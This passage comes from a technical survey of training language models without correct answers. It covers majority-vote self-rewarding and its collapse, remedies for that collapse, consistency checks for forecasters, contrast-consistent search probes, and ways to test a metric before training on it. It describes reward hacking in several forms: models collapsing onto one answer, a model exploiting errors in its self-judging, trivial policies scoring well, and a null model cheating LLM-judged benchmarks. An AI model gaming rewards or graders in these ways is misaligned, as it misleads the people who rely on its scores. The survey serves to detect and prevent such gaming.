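He and colleagues also propose using the timing of collapse to judge which models are worth training. The *model collapse step* is the first update at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards are accurate. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Finding all seven collapse steps took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

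The paper describes the measure as needing no correct answers, but its definition requires them, because checking whether a reward is accurate means comparing it with the correct answer. A version without correct answers would have to detect collapse another way, such as by a jump in agreement or in KL divergence. The evidence is also thin. Three of the models collapsed within 22 updates and the other four after 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups.

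### How one answer spreads across questions

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. The same network answers every question, so training on one can change the answers to all of them. Some parameters affect mainly one question, while others, such as a general bias towards a certain number, push every answer the same way. With $N$ questions, parameters specific to one question get about $1/N$ of the training, while the shared ones get all of it.

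Ding's model has two possible answers, plus and minus. If a question currently gets plus with probability $p$, a majority vote among three samples pushes its log-odds, on average, in proportion to

$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at $p = 0.5$, points towards the more likely answer, and is strongest when that answer's probability is about 0.79. Suppose half the questions lean towards plus and half towards minus, so that their pushes on the shared parameters cancel. Chance then moves all of them slightly towards plus. If $p$ is between 0.21 and 0.79 for these questions, the pushes towards plus get stronger and those towards minus get weaker, so the imbalance grows. Once most questions are more certain than this, the imbalance shrinks.

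Collapse is therefore a race. Training makes each question more certain at a speed proportional to $1/N$, but the speed at which the shared imbalance grows does not depend on $N$. More questions give the imbalance more time. The critical number is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect, $F_0$ is the initial push and $F_{\max} = 0.096$ is the largest possible one. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. If the model starts 62% sure of each preferred answer, $F_0$ is 0.058. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the formula gives about 500 questions, and the simulated threshold was 536. Doubling $\lambda$ would cut the number to about a quarter.

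To test the mechanism in a real network, Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Training started with correct answers, then switched to majority voting. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input always flipped the answer, so the network could not have a bias towards one answer shared across all inputs. This version never collapsed. It did collapse when Ding added a shared bias back in, and with a strong bias almost every run collapsed.

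This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause the collapse, but the theory does not predict it reliably. Predictions from a simulation based on the initial network matched the usual outcome in 71% of settings, no more often than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The threshold in He and colleagues' experiments, between 128 and 512 problems, probably also depends on the model, so it is not a safe limit for other models.

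### What the remedies can do

A remedy may just keep the right answer among a model's samples, or it may also make that answer the most common one. The table covers a question where the right answer starts in the minority.

| Remedy | Keeps the right answer among the samples | Can correct the wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | As far as it has survived by then | No |
| Labels fixed before training | No | Only through learning from other questions |
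| Training only on easy questions | Often, if it leaves this question out | Only through learning from other questions |
| Memory of earlier votes | No | Rarely |
| Higher sampling temperature | Only for longer | No |
| Entropy bonus on pooled answers | No | No |
| Bonus for rare answers | Yes, if large enough | No |
| Rewarding steady reasoning | Possibly | Possibly |
| Checking the answers | Yes, if the model still samples it | Yes |

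Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test set, so they could have used almost any of them to choose the stopping point. Early stopping keeps the early gains but needs some trusted labels, and the majorities for wrong answers have already grown by the time training stops.

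Another option is to fix the labels before training by taking the votes once, with the starting model, and storing them. Answering "0" to everything would then no longer get a high reward, because the labels don't change with the model. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, training was much more stable with fixed labels than with updated ones, and the model was about as accurate. But in the three-answer example, the stored label would most likely be wrong answer A, and training would still teach the model to stop giving the right answer.

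In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator that solves a maze by producing a video of the route. They first fine-tuned it on fixed labels, keeping a label only if at least nine of ten generated videos agreed on it. They then took a new vote among the fine-tuned model's videos to produce a second fixed set of labels, and used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with that set. The share of valid routes on new mazes rose from 59.1% to 95.6%, compared with 98.9% when the reward came from checking the route itself.

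The result is also much better than a vote among ten videos from the original model, which gave a valid route for 82.2% of the same mazes. Fixed labels can therefore lead to correct answers where the original majority was wrong, if the model learns something general from questions with good labels. This depends on agreement being a good sign of correctness, which it isn't always. When the task was to mark an object in an image, only 64.6% of the pixels that all ten videos marked belonged to the object.

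**Easy questions.** Shafayat and colleagues also trained only on the third of DAPO where the starting model's votes agreed most. This delayed the collapse through three passes over the data, and accuracy roughly matched that of training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Ding's theory would explain this, since questions with a confident answer damp a shared push instead of amplifying it. The method cannot help with questions the model gets confidently wrong.

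*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge which of two responses is better, using labels that combine the model's current votes with its past labels. A vote for the first response counts as −1 and a vote for the second as +1. The average of the current votes is added to the average of all past labels, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If five of eight current votes favour the first response, their average is −0.25. If three of four past labels favoured the second, their average is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the new label is the second response even though most current votes favour the first.

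On five tests of such judgements, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9% before training, 71.7% with plain majority voting and 73.5% with the full method, which also rewards similar written explanations. Removing the memory from the full method lowered the average to 70.4%. The training set still depended partly on labels, because Liang and colleagues had used correct answers to remove the examples that the model always judged correctly.

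Memory protects a majority from later drift, whether that majority is right or wrong. If all past labels were −1, even all eight votes for the other response would only bring the sum to zero, which earns no reward in that round.

Hwang and Hwang show that, in their model of a single question, a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the answers collapse but not whether they do. Ding tried to encourage variety with a bonus for the entropy of the answers pooled across questions. This stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers, though balanced and confident, followed a pattern unrelated to the sums. Checking only for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

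### A bonus for rare answers

Hwang and Hwang studied a bonus for answers that few other samples give. If $N_a$ of $G$ samples give answer $a$, each of those $N_a$ samples earns a bonus of $-c\ln(N_a/G)$, where $c$ sets its size. The effect depends on where the bonus enters the calculation.

Many training runs use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight samples agree and $c$ is 0.6.

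| | Each of the seven | The one that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority reward | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| Sum, before normalisation | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Majority reward after normalisation | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| Normalised reward plus bonus | 0.46 | −1.40 |

Adding the bonus before normalising the rewards gives the rare answer the higher total, and normalising doesn't change that order. Adding it afterwards leaves a larger gap to overcome. Rewards in a nearly unanimous group vary little, so dividing them by their standard deviation widens the gap between the majority answer and the rare one from 1 to about 3, while the bonus stays the same size.

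Before normalisation, the rare answer wins if $c$ is above $1/\ln(G-1)$, which is 0.51 for groups of eight. After normalisation, $c$ must be about 1.4 to prevent collapse, and near collapse the rare answer wins only if $c$ is above 1.55. A bonus that works before normalisation can therefore fail after it, but one two to three times as large can still work.

The experiment on 128 mathematics problems agreed well with these predictions. With a bonus of $c = 0.6$ applied before normalisation, at most 2% of the problems that the measure covered had collapsed onto one answer after 200 updates in each of the six runs. With the same bonus applied after normalisation, 62–77% had collapsed, about as many as with no bonus. Varying $c$ showed that the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before normalisation and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it.

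Preventing collapse had a cost:

| | Single-sample accuracy | Right answer among 32 samples | Accuracy after a separate model picks one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority vote, no bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote, bonus before normalisation | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers among the samples, but it also limited improvement on questions where the majority was right, and so lost almost all the gain in single-sample accuracy. Majority-vote training did worse in the last column. When another model was available to choose among samples, not training worked best on these problems. These results come from one small model on problems selected to be difficult for voting, so the trade-off may be better elsewhere.

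When a model trains on a single question in isolation, the bonus cannot make a correct minority answer the majority answer. The bonus depends only on how often each answer appears, so two equally likely answers would get the same expected update. For one answer to overtake another, the two would first have to become equally likely, and they would then stay that way. Hwang and Hwang prove this for every form of exploration that treats all answers alike. In a network with shared parameters, training on other questions can still change which answer is more likely.

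### Correcting a wrong majority

A reward can favour a correct minority answer only if it uses something other than the vote count. CoVo, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses the reasoning that precedes the answer. After each step, it measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer in the group of samples. It rewards samples whose steps mostly favour the answer they end with, because in the paper's data correct samples settled on their answer earlier and switched between answers less. A correct minority answer can therefore receive a higher reward than the majority answer if the reasoning that leads to it is steadier.

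In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CoVo performed about as well as training with correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on a standard mathematics test with CoVo and 51.8% with GRPO on correct answers. However, the consistency reward has the same definition gap as the majority vote. If every sample ends in "0", there is no other answer the steps could point towards, so consistency is perfect. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, which discourages this outcome but doesn't lower its consistency score. A steady but mistaken line of reasoning would also score well.

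A model can judge its own answers more reliably when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A study by He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. The model attempted 4,000 puzzles, then judged its own solutions when given a second prompt, and its judgements served as the reward. The accuracy of the rewards dropped after about 200 updates, as the model began to exploit mistakes in its judging, and then recovered to above 50%. True performance rose throughout. An instruction-trained version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%, whereas the untuned version improved with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt.

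A calculator, a program's test suite or a proof checker would be safer than the model's own judgement, because these checkers don't change as the model changes. But even a perfect checker can reward only answers that the model still produces. In the three-answer example, the right answer appears in about one sample in 500 after two rounds of majority voting, so most groups of 32 samples would contain no right answer for the checker to reward. A bonus for rare answers could keep the model producing the right answer until a checker rewards it. Hwang and Hwang plan to test such a bonus and a checker together.

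## Scoring consistency across related questions

A majority vote compares several answers to the same question. Another score compares answers to different questions whose answers should be consistent, such as the chance that a party wins an election and the chance that it loses. Both scores are meant to measure accuracy without requiring the correct answers. Psychologists have long scored questionnaires in a similar way, and by the 1940s they had found that such a score can rise while the property it is meant to measure gets worse.

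### The attenuation paradox

A test is *reliable* if repeating it would give nearly the same scores. The usual estimate of reliability is *Cronbach's alpha*, which is high when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. *Validity* here means the correlation between the total score and an outcome the test should predict, such as a diagnosis. A more reliable test is not always more valid. In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger called such cases the "attenuation paradox". *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) quotes her statement that "Reliability is paradoxical." The cases are paradoxical because random error weakens, or attenuates, correlations, so one would expect a more reliable test to be more valid.

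Suppose a test has $n$ items with equal spread, every pair of items correlates at $r$, and every item correlates with the outcome at $v$. The general formulas in Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, then reduce to

$$\alpha = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}, \qquad \text{validity} = v\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

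A higher $r$ raises alpha and lowers validity. With ten items that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome:

| Correlation between items | Cronbach's alpha | Total's correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In the last row the test asks the same thing ten times, so the total predicts the outcome no better than one item does.

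The example keeps each item's correlation with the outcome at 0.3. If the items became more consistent because they contained less random error, that correlation would rise to 0.49, assuming all ten items measure one underlying trait, and the total's correlation with the outcome would rise from 0.49 to 0.54. Alpha would be 0.98 either way, so researchers can't tell from a rise in alpha whether the items became more accurate or just more alike.

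Smits and colleagues found the conflict in real data. From ten items on a depression questionnaire answered by 242 patients, they chose the best five twice, once for alpha and once for correlation with a clinical diagnosis. The two sets shared only one item. If the items are assumed to have equal variance, the published correlations give the first set an alpha of about 0.80 and a correlation with the diagnosis of 0.33, compared with 0.63 and 0.39 for the second. The individual items' correlations with the diagnosis have the same sum in both sets, so the whole difference comes from how strongly the items correlate with each other. With 242 patients, the 0.06 gap in correlation with the diagnosis may be partly due to chance.

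Removing random error can also reduce validity when each item is only passed or failed. Engelhard describes an argument that L. R. Tucker made in 1946. If ten items are equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who passes one passes them all, so the test can only divide people into two groups. If half the people pass and ability follows a normal distribution, the score correlates 0.80 with ability. Adding normally distributed error until pairs of items correlate at 0.33 lowers alpha from 1 to 0.83 but raises the score's correlation with ability to 0.89, because people of middling ability then get middling scores.

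Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, objected that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure of validity here and proposed a curvilinear one instead. He found that the paradox still occurs with this measure, but over a smaller range.

### Consistency checks for forecasts

Consistency scores are attractive for forecasting because nobody knows the right answers until the events happen. A model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, but the check can't show which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and found many violations.

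Earlier checks measured each kind of inconsistency on its own scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common scale, the *arbitrage metric*. It treats the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and measures the largest profit a trader could guarantee. A trader who moves the price of an event from $a$ to $p$ earns $\ln(p/a)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-a}$ if it does not.

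For negation, let the model give $a$ to an event and $b$ to its opposite. The trader moves the prices to $p$ and $1-p$, and chooses $p$ so that the profit $V$ is the same either way:

$$V = \ln\frac{p^2}{a(1-b)} = \ln\frac{(1-p)^2}{(1-a)b}$$

Solving for $p$ and $1-p$ and adding them, which must give 1, yields

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

The model that gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 has a violation of 0.043. The trader moves rain to 0.60 and no rain to 0.40. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a violation of about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.10, but the violation is 0.057 because the metric penalises errors near certainty more heavily. Their second metric, called frequentist, is based on a forecaster who estimates each probability by random sampling,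 and it measures how many standard deviations the forecasts are from consistency.

### Consistency and accuracy across models

Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' results on ten consistency checks with their accuracy. They used 242 questions from two forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions were about events that came after the models' training data and had known outcomes. The forecasters were eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, most of them both with and without written reasoning. For each check, the table gives the correlation across forecasters between the average arbitrage violation and the Brier score. A positive value means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column gives the violation of a forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

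| Check | What should hold | Site questions | News questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording P changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0 |
| And-or | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| And | (P and Q) is within the limits that P and Q allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0 |
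| Or | (P or Q) is within the limits that P and Q allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0 |
| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Double conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of (P given Q) and (P given not-Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

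The conditional check has the highest correlation, 0.92, and does well on both sets of questions. The negative values are weaker evidence than they look, because Paleka and colleagues had at most 14 forecasters left after removing those that did worse than always answering 50%. With so few, correlations between about −0.53 and 0.53 could easily arise by chance.

Some of the positive correlation also reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The average of all ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly. The conditional checks correlated much more strongly, so they probably measure something specific to forecasting.

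### Passing checks without knowing anything

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks exactly. It passes the negation check because 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1, and the expected evidence check because any weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. It fails the conditional check because it gives 0.5 to both events happening, while 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the highest correlations. This may be because a model can score better on the other checks by moving its answers towards 50%, though 14 forecasters are too few to establish that.

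Averaged over the ten checks, the constant forecaster, which ignores the question, had a violation of 0.042. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the stronger reasoning models at the time, had about 0.06. Ranking forecasters by average consistency would therefore place the constant forecaster above o1-mini.

Paleka and colleagues recognise that a bad forecaster could pass a single check by always answering 50%, but they expect a variety of checks to be difficult to pass without a consistent model of the world. However, a forecaster could pass all ten by treating every basic event as an independent coin flip and applying the rules of probability to the wording. It would answer 0.5 for P, 0.25 for "P and Q", 0.75 for "P or Q" and 0.5 for "Q given P". It would have zero violation on every check, but its Brier score on the basic questions would be 0.25, the same as for always answering 50%. More checks of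 this kind would not detect this, because they test only how probabilities relate to one another.

### Forcing forecasts to be consistent

Correlations across existing models don't show what happens when someone optimises consistency. Fluri and colleagues made an early attempt to improve it by prompting GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The two probabilities should sum to 1, and the share of pairs that missed this by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Large disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, though that was only from 13 to 18 questions out of 104.

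Paleka and colleagues built a more direct method, *ArbitrageForecaster*. Given a question, it generates logically related ones, asks a base model for the probability of each, computes the consistent prices that the trader would set, and returns the price for the original question. If the model gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to its paraphrase, the method returns 0.555.

One round of correction doesn't guarantee consistency, because the paraphrase is corrected against its own paraphrase. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for its paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The method returns about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for its paraphrase, which still disagree. The researchers therefore applied the method repeatedly, up to four times. Doing this for all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the base model, so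 they tried only three. The table shows violations and Brier scores on news questions, and lower is better for both.

| Check optimised (four rounds) | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | All ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
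| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each consistency check improved when it was optimised. Optimising the negation check cut its violation by almost nine-tenths, but violation of the conditional check more than doubled and the Brier score got worse. Optimising the paraphrase or expected evidence check slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues conclude that optimising one check did not reliably improve accuracy or the other checks.

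A trader can guarantee a profit against the model's forecasts even though the corrected forecasts are less accurate, because the guarantee covers the total logarithmic score over the whole group of questions, while the Brier score in the table covers only the original question. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9, and the model gives 0.9 to the event but 0.5 to a confusingly worded negation. Arbitrage changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.11 on the negation and worsens from 0.09 to 0.11 on the original. The result would make sense if models are usually worse at negated questions, since correcting for negation would then worsen their answers to ordinary questions. Averaging over paraphrases is less risky, since the rewordings are probably about equally hard and their errors partly cancel.

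### Held-out checks

In this experiment, the negation score was most misleading for the forecasters optimised on it. The two with the lowest negation violations had the two worst Brier scores. The conditional check, which none of the runs optimised, ranked the five forecasters in roughly the same order as the Brier score did (a rank correlation of 0.8, compared with −0.7 for negation). These results illustrate why it is worth keeping some checks out of training, though they come from only five variants of one model.

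A held-out check is informative only if the optimised checks don't already imply it. If the conditional rule holds for every pair of events, applying it twice gives the double conditional rule, so a model trained on the first should pass the second without learning anything new. Negation and the conditional rule are a better pair, because always answering 50% satisfies negation but fails the conditional rule. The held-out check should also use new questions, because a model could have learned consistent answers only for the events it was trained on.

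Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency metric could exploit it. They suggest choosing checks at random for each question, or training an adversary to find checks that the model will fail. Some evidence suggests that an adversary would help. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine much stronger than any human, on positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. A search designed to find failures found large disagreements in 0.2–0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% for random positions.

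Held-out and adversarial checks make it harder to score well by being consistent on only a few checks. They would not catch the coin-flip forecaster, which passes them as easily as it passes the other checks. Worse results on the held-out checks probably mean that something has gone wrong in training, but accuracy still needs its own test even if those results improve.

### Training on real outcomes

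In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site, all with known outcomes. The reward contained no consistency term. For open-ended questions, it was the RLCR reward plus an extra point for a correct answer, which is equivalent to halving the Brier penalty. With the RLCR reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. The extra point reduced this to about 4%.

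Accuracy and calibration improved on later events. The researchers also ran the ten consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. On the arbitrage metric, violations fell on nine of the ten checks, including from 0.016 to 0.004 on the "and" check and from 0.039 to 0.033 on the conditional check, but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 on negation. On the frequentist metric, both the negation and "or" checks got worse. The paper's main text reports overall improvements of 44% and 19% on the two metrics, but its detailed results show only 15% and 4%.

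The two experiments suggest that accuracy leads to consistency more readily than the reverse. Logic partly supports this, because if every forecast is within 0.05 of the true probability, the forecasts for an event and its negation must sum to between 0.90 and 1.10. Consistent forecasts, however, can still be far from the true probabilities, as the coin-flip forecaster shows.

The two experiments are weak evidence about cause. One adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers after the model had produced them, and the other retrained a different model on thousands of examples. The retraining could have improved consistency in ways unrelated to learning about outcomes, for example by making the model's answers less variable. A fairer comparison would train three copies of one model, one on real outcomes, one on shuffled outcomes and one on consistency alone, then run the same checks on all three.

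The worse negation score shows that a model can become more accurate overall while one kind of consistency declines. One possible cause is that the model learned to give low probabilities on open-ended questions, which have many possible answers, and then did the same on yes-or-no questions. Its probabilities for an event and its negation would then sum to less than 1. Chandak and colleagues don't report these sums, which would test this explanation.

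### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have also used negation to look for knowledge inside a model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a model internally represents a statement as true even if its written answer is wrong. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), uses no correct answers to train its *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

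Each yes-or-no question produces two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The method normalises the activations for the two groups separately, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. The probe then assigns a probability of truth to each text, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average of

$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is the negation check. If it were the only term, a probe could satisfy it perfectly by always outputting 0.5. The second term rewards confidence by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. With both terms, a constant output of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and the best constant, 0.4, has a loss of 0.20. A probe that gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other has a loss of zero. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model for its answer directly.

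The added term rules out constant answers but does not make the probe track truth. Flipping every answer leaves the loss unchanged, so a perfect probe and one that is always wrong score the same. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that a probe can bring both terms of the loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. The probe gives 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. With 100 questions, $2^{100}$ labellings achieve a perfect score, and only one is correct.

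The proof allows any probe, but CCS normally uses a linear one, which can find only features that the activations represent in a simple way. To follow the banana rule, a linear probe would need a direction in the activations for the combination of "banana" and "yes", or no banana and "no". It isn't obvious that a model would represent something so useless, but Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, later found that linear probes could read such combinations from a model's activations even when the model had no apparent use for them. Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which they added one of two random words to each film review, and the probes often learned which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. When they added a fictional character's opinion, the probes often learned the opinion.

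Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial fix in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Their method groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, which removes conspicuous differences, such as the random word, before probing. This made probes better at finding the intended knowledge despite distractions. They acknowledge that the method does not separate the model's own knowledge from its representation of a character's knowledge. A small set of questions with trusted labels can show whether a probe follows the distracting word or the character's opinion, provided that the word or opinion is unrelated to the right answer. Such a probe would be right only about half the time.

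## Testing a metric before training on it

Many of the failures in the previous sections would have shown up before training, in a calculation on paper or a test on a few hundred labelled answers. The steps below go roughly from least to most effort, and each can catch artifacts that the earlier ones miss.

### Write down the property and a direct way to measure it

The description of the property should not mention the metric. For example, it could be "someone with time to check 400 answers will find most of the mistakes" rather than "low ECE". A person can measure this directly by checking that many answers. The direct measure can still be used if it is too slow or expensive for training, because the tests need it for only a limited number of outputs.

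Testing also shows how closely the metric follows the property on ordinary outputs. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build metrics from fewer than 100 human ratings per task. It measures agreement with people by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the metric and the people order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, τ ranged from 0.15 for code completion to 0.38 for product descriptions. Even at 0.38, the metric and the people disagree about the order of roughly three pairs in ten. No other method tried in the paper did better on any of the five tasks, so even a metric built to match human ratings can leave a lot for training to exploit.

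### Change the outputs and see whether the metric moves

Some changes should leave the metric alone, such as rephrasing an answer without changing its content. Others should make it worse. Ryan and colleagues score both reactions. If $s_i$ is the normalised score of output $i$, then

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[s_i^{\text{worse}} < s_i\right], \qquad \text{Stability} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s_i - s_i^{\text{same}}\right|$$

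where "worse" marks a damaged version and "same" a version of equal quality. A metric that gives every output the same score has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. One that gives random scores between 0 and 1 has a stability of 0.67 and a sensitivity of 0.5, so a stability of 0.7 is no achievement.

A tiny drop counts as much towards sensitivity as a large one, so it helps to increase the damage in steps. For confidence, one can do this by shuffling the stated values among a growing share of the questions. The running example has 500 easy questions with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and 500 hard ones with confidence 0.50 and accuracy 0.30.

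| Share of confidences shuffled | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.171 | 0.81 |
| One third | 0.125 | 0.216 | 0.71 |
| Two thirds | 0.125 | 0.261 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.225 | 0.306 | 0.50 |

ECE doesn't change until shuffling has misplaced more than two thirds of the confidences. Shuffling lowers accuracy among the answers with confidence 0.95, making them more overconfident. It raises accuracy by the same amount among the answers with confidence 0.50, making them less overconfident, so the two changes cancel. The Brier score and AUROC get worse from the start.

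A metric can also be sensitive to one kind of damage but not another. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) damaged plans for teams of AI agents in three ways. On its sensitivity scale, metrics that compare the structure of plans scored 1.04 when steps were merged, 0.72 when steps were removed and 0.29 when only the steps' descriptions were changed. Someone who tested only merged steps would overestimate how sensitive these metrics are. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) notes that a method of damaging outputs can favour some metrics by design, which is another reason to use several methods.

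### Score trivial policies

A trivial policy is a way of answering that clearly lacks the property the metric is meant to measure. In the table, self-agreement is the share of a model's samples that give its most common answer. Mistakes on hard questions are spread over seven wrong answers, as in the discussion of majority voting. The fixed answer is right on 10 of the 1,000 questions, and the model that gives it states a confidence of 1 because all its samples agree. The last column is the RLCR reward, which is correctness minus the Brier penalty.

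| Policy | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Self-agreement | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.171 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Constant confidence 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Always the same wrong answer, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 1 | 0 |
| One fixed answer to every question, confidence 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.98 |
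| Original confidences, all shuffled | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.306 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

A metric fails if any trivial policy scores at least as well as the original model. ECE, the Brier score and self-agreement all fail, so none of them should be the only training signal, though they can still be useful in combination. A policy's scores can depend on the confidence it states, so each behaviour is worth testing at several confidence levels. For example, if the model with one fixed answer stated a confidence of 0.01 instead of 1, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.01.

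AUROC is undefined when every answer is wrong. That is the only reason it doesn't fail here, and it is safest to count an undefined score as a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a similar case for automatic graders. Two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%.

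Trivial policies have also scored highly on well-known benchmarks. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave every instruction the same irrelevant response, designed to cheat the language model grading it. The null model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

### Work out the best possible score on paper

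The RLCR reward ranks the original model first in the table. So does a reward with twice the Brier penalty, which gives the original model 0.26 and the best trivial policy 0.12. But as the section on confidence rewards showed, the doubled penalty favours giving up on the hard questions, and a model that did so would score 0.36. That policy still answers half the questions well, so a tester would be unlikely to list it as trivial.

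One test is to write down the expected reward, find every policy that maximises it, and check whether all of them have the property the metric is meant to measure. For self-agreement this takes a few seconds, because any model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum, even if that answer is wrong. A learned metric has no formula simple enough to maximise by hand, so testing it requires experiments.

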